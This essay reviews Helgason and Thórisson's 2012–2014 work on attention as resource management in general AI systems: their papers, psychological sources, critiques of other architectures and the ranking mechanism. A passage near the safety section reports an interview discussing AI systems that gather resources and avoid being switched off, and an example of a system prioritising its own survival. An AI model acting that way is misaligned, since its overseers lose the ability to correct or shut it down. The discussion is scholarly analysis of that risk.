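# Helgason and Thórisson on attention as resource management in general AI systems

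## What Helgason and Thórisson meant by attention

Helgi Páll Helgason and Kristinn R. Thórisson are AI researchers who worked together at Reykjavik University in Iceland. Between 2012 and 2014 they published a theory of attention for general AI systems and an accompanying design. Eric Nivel, a colleague at the university, co-wrote three of the papers. They used "attention" to mean managing a system's limited processing, memory and time across all its data and processes. They argued that a machine with broad abilities that works in the everyday world will nearly always receive more information than it can process before it has to act, so its builders must give it a way to decide what to process first.

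### Authors and publications

The work grew out of Helgason's doctorate in computer science. Thórisson, who also directed the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), supervised it. The committee included Pei Wang of Temple University, whose view of intelligence underlies much of the thesis, and Ricardo Sanz of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. The AI researcher Joscha Bach was the examiner. Part of the funding came from HUMANOBS, an EU project on humanoids that learn social and communicative skills by observation, and part from Rannís in Iceland.

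Helgason and Thórisson gave an early sketch of the mechanism in *Attention Capabilities for AI Systems*, a paper for the 2012 ICINCO conference on control and robotics. The same year, *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgason, 2012) reviewed nine existing AI architectures and named resource management as one of four marks of an autonomous system. *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures* (Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson, 2012), presented at the AGI conference in Oxford that December, gave a fuller design. Helgason worked the design out at length in a June 2013 thesis, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. *Predictive Heuristics for Decision-Making in Real-World Environments* (Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), presented at the AGI conference in Beijing that summer, dealt with the choice of actions. The last of the series, the journal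 paper *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems* (Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014), restated the design and added material on trading off conflicting goals.

The Oxford paper won the Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea. According to the terms that the AGI Conference published a year later, the $1,000 prize goes to the most creative and scientifically plausible idea about achieving AGI, so it doesn't require a working system. In IIIM's *Kurzweil 2012 Awards Interview* (2012), Thórisson said the work had seemed "completely isolated" from everything else in the field. He said that either "we are simply nuts" or the team had found an important topic that everyone else had missed, and he took the award as proof of the latter. The award is weak proof, because the field was small and its members knew each other well. Bach co-edited the Oxford proceedings, and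 Wang co-wrote the Beijing paper and co-edited the volume that contains it.

### What the word covers

In ordinary use, attention means picking out some sights or sounds and ignoring others. The Oxford paper starts from a broader phrase, "cognitive resource management", and extends that meaning in two ways.

Attention in this design has to select processes as well as data. The system is assumed to consist of very many small parts: data items, which are small typed units of information, and processes, which are small pieces of program code that run on data items of a matching type. Any data item might go to a large number of processes, most of them useless at that moment, so the system also has to choose which processes to run. Helgason gives the example of adding two numbers in one's head, an operation that the mind calls up when it needs it. A psychologist can perhaps ignore this choice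 and assume that the brain's wiring sends information to the right place, but an engineer has no such wiring and has to build the choice in. Helgason calls the inclusion of process control a conscious decision about scope. It widened the design so much that the Oxford paper ends with the concession that a design for attention had turned into "a near-complete control mechanism for cognitive architectures".

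Attention is also directed inward, because a large AI system produces more data about its own operation than it can examine. In the ICINCO paper, Helgason and Thórisson describe a system that detects that one of its processes repeatedly fails in a certain kind of situation. When the situation returns, the system can switch that process off and use another, or set itself the goal of learning one. To detect the pattern, it must devote some of its resources to monitoring itself. Helgason and Thórisson therefore require the host architecture, meaning the complete AI system in which the attention mechanism is built, to handle internal and external data in the same way, so that a single mechanism can serve for both.

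For Helgason and Thórisson, attention is how a whole system selects which processing to carry out, given the time and computing power it has left. Most readers now know the word from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, where attention is a built-in step that calculates how much each piece of the input should count in processing every other piece.

### General intelligence and constructivist AI

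Helgason's thesis uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an engineered system that can learn new tasks and adapt to environments its designers did not specify. Helgason distinguishes degrees of generality. A household robot that copes with new furniture, appliances and residents is general across tasks, but only within homes. A system that could work in any physical environment it can sense with something like human senses is more general. The most general kind could work with any sensors and actuators, and includes a system that trades on a stock market and has no body in the usual sense. Helgason aims for this last kind, so the design must not assume anything about vision, hearing or any other particular channel.

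The thesis adopts Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability of an information system, adapting through experience, to "achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". Thórisson illustrated the idea in the IIIM interview by pointing out that nobody can be certain of not dying in an accident tomorrow. Most people would pay a good deal for that certainty, but they have to plan their day without it.

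Helgason acknowledges that adopting Wang's definition means rejecting others, including Alan Turing's test and Marvin Minsky's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, which does not mention time. If scarcity is part of what intelligence means, it follows almost directly that an intelligent system must manage scarce resources. But someone who prefers Minsky's definition can accept everything Helgason says about scarcity and still regard attention as an engineering matter, separate from intelligence. To persuade that reader, Helgason also needs the argument, based on the conditions of real environments, that attention is necessary in practice.

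The other commitment is to constructivist AI, Thórisson's method of building a small initial system, the seed, that extends and revises its own structure from experience. Thórisson contrasts it with constructionist methods, in which people design and code every part by hand. Helgason supports the method by noting that Windows XP had 40 million lines of code and needed hundreds of corrective updates, while the human neocortex alone has about 30 billion neurons. Helgason admits that lines of code and neurons are not comparable units, so the figures only suggest that a mind is too complicated to write by hand. A firmer reason is that a system that meets tasks and surroundings nobody foresaw will break down unless it can change itself. The method draws on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's intelligence develops, but Thórisson expects the thinking processes themselves, as well as knowledge,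 to develop through experience.

Constructivist AI is much of the reason Helgason and Thórisson emphasize internal data. A system that rebuilds itself has to monitor and evaluate its own parts while it does its other work, all with the same limited resources.

### Ideas from psychology

Helgason and Thórisson took only what looked useful from psychology, as they were not trying to model the brain. They left out known weaknesses of human attention such as the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears 150 to 450 milliseconds after a first.

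The starting point was a 1953 study in which Colin Cherry played a different spoken message into each ear and asked listeners to follow one of them. Afterwards they could report nothing that was said in the other message, though some recalled simple features such as the speaker's gender. Yet people deep in conversation at a noisy party sometimes hear their own name from across the room, which psychologists call the cocktail party effect. The Oxford paper concludes that two kinds of control must be running at once. Top-down attention gives priority to information that bears on current goals and predictions, while bottom-up attention favors new or unexpected information, whatever the goals. A system with only top-down attention would keep working and miss the event that ruins its plan, while one with only bottom-up attention could react but could hardly carry out a task of several steps. The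 right balance depends on circumstances, so the paper proposes that the system learn it from experience.

Psychologists disagreed about where in this process selection takes place. Donald Broadbent's 1958 filter model is an early-selection model, in which a filter passes or blocks sounds by their simple physical features, and blocked sounds receive no further processing. In the Deutsch-Norman model, a late-selection model, incoming information activates related memories, which then compete, and the most active are processed further.

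The party example counts against Broadbent because a name spoken across a room has no physical feature that marks it out, so the listener must already have analysed it for meaning to some degree. The experimental support is more mixed than the Oxford paper suggests. In the thesis, Helgason reports listening tests by Noelle Wood and Nelson Cowan in which only about a third of subjects noticed their name in the message they were ignoring, and those who did briefly lost track of the other message. Helgason also cites brain recordings by Elana Zion Golumbic and colleagues from 2013 as support for late selection. They found that lower auditory regions still represent ignored speech, but detected no tracking of it in higher regions. This shows that ignored speech is not lost at the ear, but the lack of detected tracking in higher regions is harder to reconcile with a full analysis of its meaning.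 Together, the results show that people process some of what they ignore, but leave open how much.

The case for late selection in machines does not depend on settling this, because designers of a general system cannot list in advance the surface features of everything that will turn out to matter. Helgason and colleagues give the example of slight changes in the surroundings that come before an important event. An early filter would probably discard these changes, leaving the system unprepared for the event.

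Two later models shaped the design more directly. Eric Knudsen's 2007 framework combines four processes. Bottom-up filters pick out rare or important stimuli, which activate memories. Top-down control makes some memories easier to activate than others. The memories compete, and the most active enter working memory, whose contents guide the top-down control. Robert Desimone and John Duncan, writing about vision in 1995, also described attention as a competition. Their account includes an attentional template, a short-term description of what the viewer is looking for, such as its shape, colour or location. The 2012 papers keep the word "template". The thesis uses the term "attentional pattern" for a template, derived from a goal or a prediction, that raises the priority of matching data items.

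### Ranking instead of filtering

The authors' most practical conclusion, drawn from the models of competition, was that a system should rank information rather than filter it. A filter accepts or rejects each data item when it arrives, before the system knows how much processing capacity it will have when the item's turn comes. If the system could handle a hundred items in the next second, a filter that passes forty wastes capacity, and one that passes four hundred still leaves the system to choose among them. Rejected items are also gone, so the system cannot reconsider them when circumstances change. Helgason adds that selecting from a large body of data in one uninterruptible step takes time, and events may make the selection obsolete before it finishes.

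Under ranking, every data item receives a priority value and stays available. The system chooses what to process only at the moment of execution, when its free capacity is known, starting with the highest priority. It ranks processes in the same way. Quick, shallow checks on arriving data are still useful, since they can raise an item's priority for being new without excluding other items.

The 2012 papers hardly discuss the resources that ranking itself uses. A filter does almost no work on the items it rejects, whereas a ranking system has to score items that it may never process and keep them in memory meanwhile. Helgason acknowledges in the thesis that attention itself uses up part of the system's resources. Whether ranking is a better choice than filtering therefore depends on how much computation the scores require.

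### The 2012 criticism of earlier architectures

The Oxford paper evaluates three earlier architectures, NARS, LIDA and CLARION, against these ideas. It relies on their published descriptions and reports no tests of the systems.

Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), comes closest to what Helgason and colleagues want. Each task has an urgency value, which falls over time at a rate set by a second value, durability. Tasks compete for processing by urgency, so NARS ranks them but does not filter them. Helgason and colleagues object that developers set the priorities of the original goals, which leaves part of the job of attention outside the system and limits its autonomy. They also object that NARS represents only the order of events, without the finer control that absolute times would allow. Helgason softens the first objection in his thesis. NARS answers questions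 that come from outside, and outside priorities do no harm for that purpose, but they would become a problem if it had to control a robot, with far more tasks arriving. On time, Helgason finds Wang's case against managing tasks by deadlines convincing. Wang would have a system keep an answer ready and improve it for as long as time allows, but a robot that must move before something hits it still needs a clock.

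LIDA models a theory of human consciousness. In each operating cycle, small programs called attentional codelets gather data into coalitions that compete for the system's resources, and LIDA can learn to select data better. The Oxford paper criticizes LIDA for ignoring the resources available and for ranking data but not processes. The first criticism is doubtful, because six months later Helgason, citing newer descriptions of LIDA, wrote in the thesis that it does weigh available time and resources when it sets the priority of information. The 2014 journal paper by Helgason and colleagues still repeats the original criticism, without explaining the difference. The thesis does fault LIDA for counting time in operating cycles and having no real-time provisions in its control mechanisms.

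CLARION, Ron Sun's architecture, has a separate subsystem that selects information, chooses learning methods and adjusts the settings of other parts. The Oxford paper faults it for lacking integrated handling of time and ignoring the availability of resources. Sun told Helgason in 2012 that CLARION had considerably more potential for real-time processing than the published material showed, so this criticism may apply more to the documentation than to the system.

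Helgason and Thórisson criticize all three architectures for largely neglecting bottom-up attention and for not fully integrating the choice of data with the choice of processes. Both criticisms assume the researchers' broad sense of "attention", which other builders of such systems did not share. John Laird, who develops the long-running architecture SOAR, told Helgason in 2010 that attention was "processing that belongs to the perceptual side", and SOAR has no explicit mechanism for controlling attention.

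## The argument from limited resources, real time and safety

Helgason and Thórisson argue that the designers of a general system cannot know in advance what its senses should pick out, so the system itself has to choose what to process while it runs. Laird's view of attention as part of perception would be enough for a machine whose designers did know this. In the Oxford paper, Helgason and colleagues call attention mechanisms "an absolute necessity" for general systems. Helgason's thesis contains most of the supporting argument.

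### Why a general system has to select while it runs

The argument starts from the fact that an ordinary environment contains more information than any brain or computer can process in the time available. Helgason defines a real-world environment as one that a system can only partly observe and predict, that varies continuously, and that keeps changing whether or not the system is ready. Better sensors would not solve the problem, because perception uses processing power too. For example, a robot with cameras pointing in every direction would still have to analyse all the pictures.

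Deadlines make limited resources a bigger problem, because neither a person nor a robot in a dangerous situation can pause events to think. Engineers of real-time systems usually count a late answer as wrong. Helgason adopts a softer standard because a system that is still learning will often be late. He treats a late correct answer as still correct but less valuable. He also concedes that a machine with infinite processing power could in theory keep up without an attention mechanism.

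By 2013, many AI systems already worked in information-rich environments without anything Helgason would call attention. He attributes this to their designers, who had selected the relevant information for them. A chess program needs only the state of the board, which he puts at 192 bits, and the board doesn't change while the program computes its move. His other example is a security system that only has to find and identify people. It monitors 20 cameras, each sending 24 high-definition frames a second, for a total of about 1.3 GB of data a second. If one frame in ten shows a person, and the features that identify the person take up an eighth of the frame, the useful data come to about 16.5 MB a second.

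That is an 80-fold cut, and it depends on knowing beforehand that only people will ever matter. Helgason assumed these proportions for illustration. The system still has to run a quick check on all 1.3 GB to find the people, so the saving applies only to the later stages, which take more computation.

A general system has no such specification to work from. Thórisson and Helgason illustrated this in their 2012 review with an imaginary exploration robot, which Helgason used again in the thesis. Its owners might send it to Mars, the Sahara, the Amazon jungle or the deep ocean, and its builders do not know which. It has some general knowledge and the goals of exploring and surviving, but has not been told what to look for. Any of its sensory data might matter, and it cannot process all of them in depth, so it needs attention. To direct its attention, it needs to predict what will happen next.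 It also has to reason about its predictions, because it cannot learn by trial and error from irreversible mistakes such as falling off a cliff.

Helgason's example of financial trading shows that narrow and general systems differ in degree. A basic trading system runs fixed strategies on instruments that people have picked, so it can subscribe to just the data it needs. A learning system decides which strategy to apply to which instrument. Any market might be relevant, and the system cannot check every combination, so it has to rank them, perhaps by past profit. An autonomous system also invents strategies, and Helgason counts only this one as general. But the learning system already has to select among combinations while it runs, so systems some way short of general intelligence also need attention.

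### Too many options to evaluate

The system must also choose what to do with the data it selects. Helgason considers a system with 10,000 processes and 25,000 data items. If every process takes one item of any kind, there are 250 million possible pairings at each moment. If every process took two items, there would be more than three trillion combinations. Data items have types, and a process accepts only matching ones, so the number could also be much lower. If each process accepted one item in a hundred, 2.5 million pairings would remain, which is still a lot to check before each small step.

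Physical actions are even harder to evaluate because a robot sets its motors with continuous values, and a single motor command stored in 32 bits can have more than four billion values. Helgason and colleagues conclude in the 2014 journal paper that a system could not evaluate all its possible actions, even in simulation.

In 1989 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed metareasoning, in which an agent treats its own computations as actions and weighs how much further thinking might improve its choice against the time it takes. Helgason credits this work with recognizing the right problem but doubts that the solution is practical. Estimating the expected utility of even one small step is difficult. Doing so for every possible action is infeasible, and deciding which actions to leave out is itself a resource management problem. The practical applications were search problems, in which a program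 works through a defined set of states, but a robot in the open has no such set.

Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean's anytime algorithms, also from 1989, give some answer whenever they are stopped and a better one if they can keep running. Helgason thinks they could be useful inside a general system, for instance to generate predictions. He rejects them as the overall method of control because they require a problem that divides into parts and a computation that proceeds in uniform rounds. He still says that a general system as a whole must behave in an anytime fashion, and he criticizes Boddy and Dean for leaving open how to build such a system.

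Helgason overstates the wider case against decision theory when he says that it commonly assumes perfect information and a predictable environment, because expected utility is calculated to deal with uncertain outcomes. Later in the thesis he makes a better objection to Markov decision processes, which assign a probability to each possible result of an action. In the standard version, the probabilities are fixed and cover only outcomes that somebody has already described, so the model cannot represent a new kind of event.

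### Predictive heuristics

A conventional search program lists every possible next state, scores each one, and takes the action that leads to the best one. Helgason's alternative, the "predictive heuristics" of the Beijing paper's title, generates only a few futures. The system proposes some actions relevant to its goals, along with the option of doing nothing, and predicts from experience what would follow from each. The predictions can look ahead by different amounts of time rather than one fixed step, perhaps a tenth of a second for one and an hour for another.

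The system then scores each future. For every active goal, it combines the goal's priority with its urgency, which depends on how far the predicted moment lies from the goal's deadline, compared with the other futures under consideration. It adds the result if the future achieves the goal and subtracts it if not. Finally it multiplies the total by the likelihood of the prediction, which it works out from the record of the process that made it:

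likelihood = confidence × (success rate − 0.5) + 0.5

confidence = n ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of predictions the process has made so far, and the success rate is the share that came true. Helgason based both formulas on the ones that Wang uses in NARS to judge the truth of statements. They give these values:

| Predictions made | Correct | Success rate | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
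| 0 | 0 | 0.50 (default) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The likelihood formula simplifies to (correct predictions + ½) ÷ (n + 1), which is the same as adding one imaginary, half-successful trial to the record. This correction is small, so a short run of lucky predictions can raise the score a lot. A process that was right once in one attempt scores almost as high as one that was right 8 times in 10, and after a second lucky guess it scores higher. Helgason notes that the values are meant only for comparing predictions and are not true probabilities. But the system uses that comparison to choose its actions, so a new and untested predictor could easily rank highest.

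For a plan with several steps, the system multiplies the likelihoods together. Three predictions in a row, each with a likelihood of 0.77, give about 0.46, so a plan quickly loses value as it gets longer.

A more serious weakness is that the method scores futures, but the system has to choose actions, and one action can lead to several futures. Suppose an aircraft has two equally important goals, to arrive on time and to stay undamaged, each worth 1. A risky shortcut has a 0.4 likelihood of achieving both and a 0.6 likelihood of failing both. A slow route will keep the aircraft undamaged but make it late. The successful shortcut scores 0.8, the crash −1.2 and the slow route 0. If the system picks the future with the highest score and takes the action leading to it, as Helgason describes, it takes the shortcut. If it instead added the scores for both outcomes of the shortcut, it would get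 −0.4 and take the slow route. The scoring formula alone does not prevent the system from choosing the shortcut, but Helgason does say that a system that predicts something undesirable can set itself the goal of avoiding it, which might.

In 2014, Helgason and colleagues took a different approach to conflicting goals, based on research into multi-objective optimization. A system can first discard any action that does worse than another on every goal it might have, rather than adding everything into one score. Among the remaining actions, they recommend looking for a "knee", a point beyond which a slightly better result on one goal means a much worse result on another. An aircraft might save several minutes by flying a little faster, and the knee would be the speed at which fuel use starts to climb steeply.

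Predictive heuristics also leave part of the original difficulty unsolved. The system avoids listing all possible actions by proposing a few good ones, but Helgason says little about how it finds them. The system bases its predictions on the data that attention prioritizes, and attention sets those priorities partly from predictions, so a system with a mistaken picture of its surroundings could keep attending to the wrong data. It also cannot foresee an event that nothing in its experience suggests. Helgason accepts this limit and adds that no known intelligence can do better. This limit is one reason the design needs bottom-up attention, which can at least detect a surprising event once it has happened.

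### From selection to a single mechanism

The premises about real environments are convincing, though limited in scope, and they do not depend on Wang's definition of intelligence, which assumes scarcity. A machine with finite hardware, real deadlines and no list of what matters must leave some data unprocessed, and it will do better if it chooses well which data to process.

Helgason supports this by comparing robots with people. He wrote in 2013 that the human brain had, by most measures, more processing capacity than any existing computer and still needed a sophisticated attention mechanism, so a robot with less capacity could hardly manage without one. The comparison makes the claim plausible but cannot prove it. Evolution had to work with a brain that runs on little energy and controls a single body, and an engineer may find solutions that evolution could not.

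The larger gap in the argument is that the need for some selection does not establish the need for one mechanism that covers the whole system. A robot could have a camera that reports only movement, a planner with a fixed time limit, and an ordinary operating system that divides processor time among its programs. It would select while it runs, but no part of it would rank all its data and processes together. Helgason and Thórisson could answer that somebody has to set the camera's threshold and the planner's time limit, and that these settings will be wrong in an environment nobody foresaw. That is a good argument for letting the system learn the settings, but it could learn them separately for each part.

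Thórisson and Nivel (2009) gave a reason for the system-wide view three years before the Oxford paper. They called attention, learning and the handling of time "transversal" features, meaning features that affect much of what a mind does, and argued that designers must therefore plan the whole architecture around them. This makes sense when the parts share one processor, because two parts can each make sensible choices and still deprive each other of processing time, so something has to determine which goes first. But a simple rule for sharing the processor might be enough.

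In *Homo Heuristicus*, a paper on human decisions, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) offer a rival answer to the problem of limited resources. They say the mind relies on an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules, each of which ignores part of the available information. They argue that such a mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than one that relies on general-purpose processing and uses more resources. Like Helgason and Thórisson, they think an intelligent system should ignore a great deal, but they think it can do so with many small, specialized rules. The toolbox is less useful to a robot in an unfamiliar environment, because the rules exploit evolved human capacities that a new machine lacks. The robot would also need some way to pick the right rule.

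Helgason and colleagues make more cautious claims about their own design than about attention in general. They acknowledge in the Oxford paper that other workable mechanisms might not need all the features they require of a host architecture. They make a strong case for selection at run time, but a weaker one for handling all selection through a single system of priorities.

### Missed events and overload

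The danger Helgason and Thórisson describe is mostly that a system will fail to notice something. In the Oxford paper, Helgason and colleagues apply the term "operational risk" both to giving too much capacity to top-down attention and to discarding information before relating it to the system's experience. In the ICINCO paper, Helgason and Thórisson treat meeting time limits as a condition of "safe and successful operation". They warn that a system built as if its resources were infinite may crash when data arrive faster than it can process them.

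Ranking lowers these risks but does not remove them. An overloaded system never reaches the items at the bottom of its list, so if it scores an important event too low, it will miss that event just as a filter would.

The design's other safety benefit is graceful degradation, which means performance declines gradually under overload instead of collapsing. A robot with more goals than it can pursue, or with a failed processor, should keep working on the most important goals and delay the rest. Helgason contrasts this with systems that carry on as usual and miss deadlines and important events. His design needs no special provision for overload because the system always works from the highest priority down, so with less capacity it leaves more of the low-priority tasks undone. This works only if the priorities are rational, as he notes, because otherwise an overloaded robot drops the wrong tasks.

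The thesis contains one extended example of danger, in which somebody on the ground fires a missile at an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's current goals are to reach its destination on time, follow the instructions of air traffic control and save fuel. None of these goals concerns missiles, but bottom-up attention gives data about the missile a high priority because it is a new moving object. Helgason notes that this would work even if the aircraft had just dodged another missile, since the second one is also a new object. The system then processes the data and either recognizes the missile from what it knows or predicts from its path that the two will collide. It creates evasion goals with the highest possible priority, which take most of its resources while the other goals wait.

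This thought experiment works under favorable conditions, since the missile is the only new object in the sky. If an attacker released a hundred decoys, the aircraft would have a hundred more new objects to examine, and novelty would no longer distinguish the missile. The aircraft also has only a few seconds after noticing the object to predict the collision.

This argument concerns whether a system notices what matters to its goals. In their work on attention, Helgason and Thórisson do not address whether the goals themselves are good, and the mechanism would work as efficiently for a harmful goal as for a harmless one.

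### Thórisson on the safety of such systems

A year after the thesis, Thórisson discussed safety more broadly in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Asked whether designers should build general AI for safety from the ground up, as they do with autopilot software, he first addressed policy. He opposed bans on research because a ban would have to hold in every country and because people are bad at guessing which research will prove useful. He preferred to regulate applications, as governments do with explosives and uranium. He had also written a license condition, the CADIA Clause, which forbids using software to invade privacy, violate human rights, cause bodily or emotional distress, or commit or prepare acts of war. He compared the dangers of AI in 2014 to those of firearms, power tools and computer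 viruses, but allowed that this might change radically in the coming decades.

He then addressed the fear, which he attributed to Stephen Hawking among others, that a superhuman AI would invent its own subgoals and that nobody could control them. Thórisson thought this fear assumed that future systems would share the faults of present software, which is brittle, unpredictable in unfamiliar situations and has no understanding of its own workings. He expected AERA, the constructivist system that he and Nivel were developing, to be different. It runs on explicit logic, its knowledge grows guided by top-level goals from its programmers, and it can examine itself. People can also "open the hood and take a look inside". He thought future superhuman software might be more like "an autonomous hammer" than a power-hungry dictator. He also said the research was only half done and these questions needed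 much more work.

Explicit logic makes a system easier to inspect, but it does not make it predictable. A program that rewrites itself in response to an unpredictable world can end up in a state that nobody foresaw, even if every step follows fixed rules. Thórisson illustrated predictability by saying that you can be fairly sure your grandmother will not rob a bank, because you know her history and you know other people. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new type of machine.

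The hammer is also hard to reconcile with the missile example. Thórisson said that his group's approach could produce a system that preserves its environment, the opposite of self-preservation at any cost. Helgason had called it rational in most cases to assume that survival is one of a system's top-level goals, and the aircraft in his example put everything else on hold to protect itself. The same attention mechanism could support either system, depending on the goals its designers give it.

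Muehlhauser objected that Hawking and others were probably worried about a different argument, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that view, a system can work as its designers intended and still do great harm, because almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Muehlhauser asked whether Thórisson's points undercut this reasoning as well. Thórisson replied "Yes, absolutely", and the interview ended there. Most of his earlier points concerned brittle and opaque software, which is not what Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. His remark about looking inside the system is more relevant, since people who can read a system's subgoals have a chance to stop a bad one. But they would have to find it in time, among the thousands of small parts of a system that keeps changing itself.

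## How the design ranks information and processes

The attention mechanism ranks the same small data items and processes that people would have to search to find a bad subgoal. Each data item has a saliency, its priority relative to other data items, and each process has an activation, its priority relative to other processes. In the Oxford paper, Helgason and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to have object O1 in position P1. Suppose the system is a household robot, O1 is a box on the floor and P1 is a place on a shelf. While the robot is lifting the box, a cat walks in.

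### What the host architecture must provide

Helgason would have liked a mechanism that works in any AI architecture, but he concluded that this was impossible because managing resources affects too much of how a system operates. The 2012 papers set four requirements for the host architecture, and the thesis extends the list to six:

- Data items and processes are small and numerous. No single step takes long, and the system can more easily work out what would happen if it changed one of its parts.
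- Data trigger all processing. A process runs only when suitable data are available, so the system has no fixed operating cycle and can pursue several goals at different speeds.
- The system treats data from its sensors and data about its own operation in the same way.
- Goals are explicit data items. Each one describes a desired state of some part of the world, such as the position of the box, and has a priority.
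- The system can make predictions.
- The system represents knowledge in symbols at some level, because it has to compare the state a goal describes with the data that arrive.

The last requirement still allows neural networks to do the lower-level work. Helgason thinks a system built mainly from neural networks would become a better candidate if researchers found a way to express in symbols what the networks represent.

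The mechanism also depends on a program that turns pixels from the robot's camera into symbolic statements it can rank, such as "box 1 is at this position". Helgason counts this program as part of the sensor. That is practical, but the program still acts as an early filter, since the mechanism cannot rank anything the program fails to report.

### The selection loop

Helgason gives a very simple procedure for choosing what to run:

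1. Find the process with the highest activation.
2. Find the most salient data item that this process can use.
3. Run the process on that item.
4. Return to step 1.

Running a process produces new data items or commands, such as moving the robot's arm or turning its camera. The loop never has to list all the possible pairings of processes and data, which could number in the millions. It is fixed and only applies the priorities that other components set. If researchers switched those components off, the robot would keep running processes, but in an arbitrary order. This would let them measure how much each component contributes.

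Taken literally, the loop would run the same process on the same item repeatedly until one of the priorities changed. An implementation would need another rule, perhaps that a process never uses the same input twice. Helgason suggests studying the NARS approach as a way to give low-priority items an occasional turn. In NARS, a higher priority only makes an item more likely to be selected. He leaves planning over several steps to the host architecture.

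### Priority from goals and predictions

The goal-driven data prioritizer, the first of the thesis's three components, raises the saliency of data that bear on current goals and predictions. The robot's goal might be stored as "box1.position = (2.0, 0.0, 1.5)". The prioritizer replaces the numbers with wildcards to make an attentional pattern, "box1.position = (any, any, any)". Any data item that reports the box's position matches the pattern, and its saliency rises in line with the goal's priority. A goal with several conditions produces one pattern for each. The system removes the patterns when it achieves the goal, fails or gives up.

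Predictions produce patterns in the same way. If the robot predicts that the box will be a meter off the floor in two seconds, it prioritizes data about the box's height, so it notices if the box slips. Helgason calls a slip "explicitly unexpected", because it contradicts a prediction. The cat is "implicitly unexpected", because the robot made no prediction about it. Attentional patterns can detect the slip, but the robot needs another component to notice the cat.

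The mechanism became less like a filter in later papers. In the ICINCO paper, Helgason and Thórisson wrote that an item matching no template could not trigger any processing unless bottom-up attention caught it. From the Oxford paper onward, such an item gets no extra saliency from the mechanism but stays available.

The patterns also became narrower. Helgason and colleagues had the goal about O1 match all data about O1, while the rule in the thesis matches only data about the property the goal mentions. This saves processing, but the robot gives no extra priority to data showing that the box is leaking or the shelf is full unless it has other goals or predictions about those things. Top-down attention therefore depends heavily on how well the host architecture divides a task into subgoals and predicts what could go wrong.

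### Priority from novelty

The novelty-driven data prioritizer should detect the cat. Helgason bases it on a link that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber drew between novelty and data compression. A file compresses well if it contains a lot of repetition, so a new event that compressed well when added to a record of the system's whole past would resemble something that had happened before. But no system could store its whole past and compress it again for every event, so the prioritizer sorts data items into categories and counts them.

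It calculates two scores. Qualitative novelty measures how unusual it is to receive this kind of information:

qualitative novelty = average of (1 − the category's share of past data), over all categories that the item belongs to

Suppose a data item reports the position of the box. Of the robot's past data, 80% were observations, 50% were observations of the box and 20% were observations of its position. The item's qualitative novelty is the average of these proportions, (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

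Quantitative novelty measures how unusual the reported value is. If the box is somewhere the robot has rarely seen it, this score might be 0.9. The prioritizer averages the two scores, which gives 0.7, and adds the result to the item's saliency.

For numerical values, the prioritizer keeps a running average and standard deviation, assumes that values follow a bell curve, and gives higher novelty scores to less probable values. This works badly for an object that is usually in one of two places. If a box spends half its time on the floor and half on a shelf, its average height is halfway between them, so the prioritizer would give its lowest novelty score to the box hanging in mid-air at that height.

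A smaller problem is that the sum can exceed the allowed range. Helgason defines saliency as a number between 0 and 1, but a goal priority of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.7 add up to 1.3. If the system capped saliency at 1, many important items could tie for first place. If it rescaled all the values, it would have to do so again as new items arrived.

An item that fits no existing category gets the maximum novelty score, 1.0. The robot has never recorded anything about this cat, so the first report of the cat's position gets that score, even though none of the robot's goals involves cats.

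As reports about the cat accumulate, their categories make up a larger share of past data, so the reports become less novel and the system habituates to them. The counts also have to fade with time, or an older system would habituate more slowly. Fifty reports about the cat would make up a third of the data of a robot that had recorded only 100 other items, but about 0.005% of the data of one that had recorded a million. In the ICINCO paper, Helgason and Thórisson also wanted familiar things to become novel again after an absence. A sound after a long silence should attract attention at first, but not if it continues.

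Habituation applies to the individual cat, which creates a difficulty in busy places. In Helgason's example of a self-driving car, the system labels a new pedestrian "Pedestrian_1" and gives the first observation the maximum novelty of 1.0. The next pedestrian might be "Pedestrian_2", whose first observation also needs a new category. By this rule, a car on a crowded street would give maximum novelty to every person who came into view, however many it had already seen. The same could happen with one cat if the robot lost sight of it behind a sofa and gave it a new label when it came out.

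A partial solution may lie in another passage of the thesis, where Helgason writes that new categories enter the average with a probability of zero. Data in a new category would then not always get the maximum score. If 80% of past data were observations and 50% were observations of pedestrians, a new pedestrian would score (0.2 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.57. A new kind of object would score higher, so the car would be less distracted by crowds. But Helgason's worked examples use the maximum.

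Helgason also considered defining novelty as anything the system had failed to predict. This would need no separate record of past data, but the system would have to predict every aspect of its surroundings, including those irrelevant to its goals. He thought this too demanding, but said that predicting only some events might be practical.

### Choosing processes

The third component, the experience-driven process prioritizer, activates processes that helped with similar goals in the past. When the robot succeeds in putting a cup on a table, for example, the prioritizer traces the chain of processing back from the result and makes an entry for every process that contributed. Each entry records the goal, the process and a utility score taken from the goal's priority. Helgason calls these entries the contextualized process performance history.

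The robot will rarely have the same goal twice, so the system generalizes these entries. It can combine entries about moving the cup to two different positions into one about moving it anywhere. If the host architecture has a hierarchy of concepts, the system can extend the entry from this cup to all cups and then to all physical objects. The goal about the box matches the broadest entry, so the processes that gripped and lifted the cup receive more activation.

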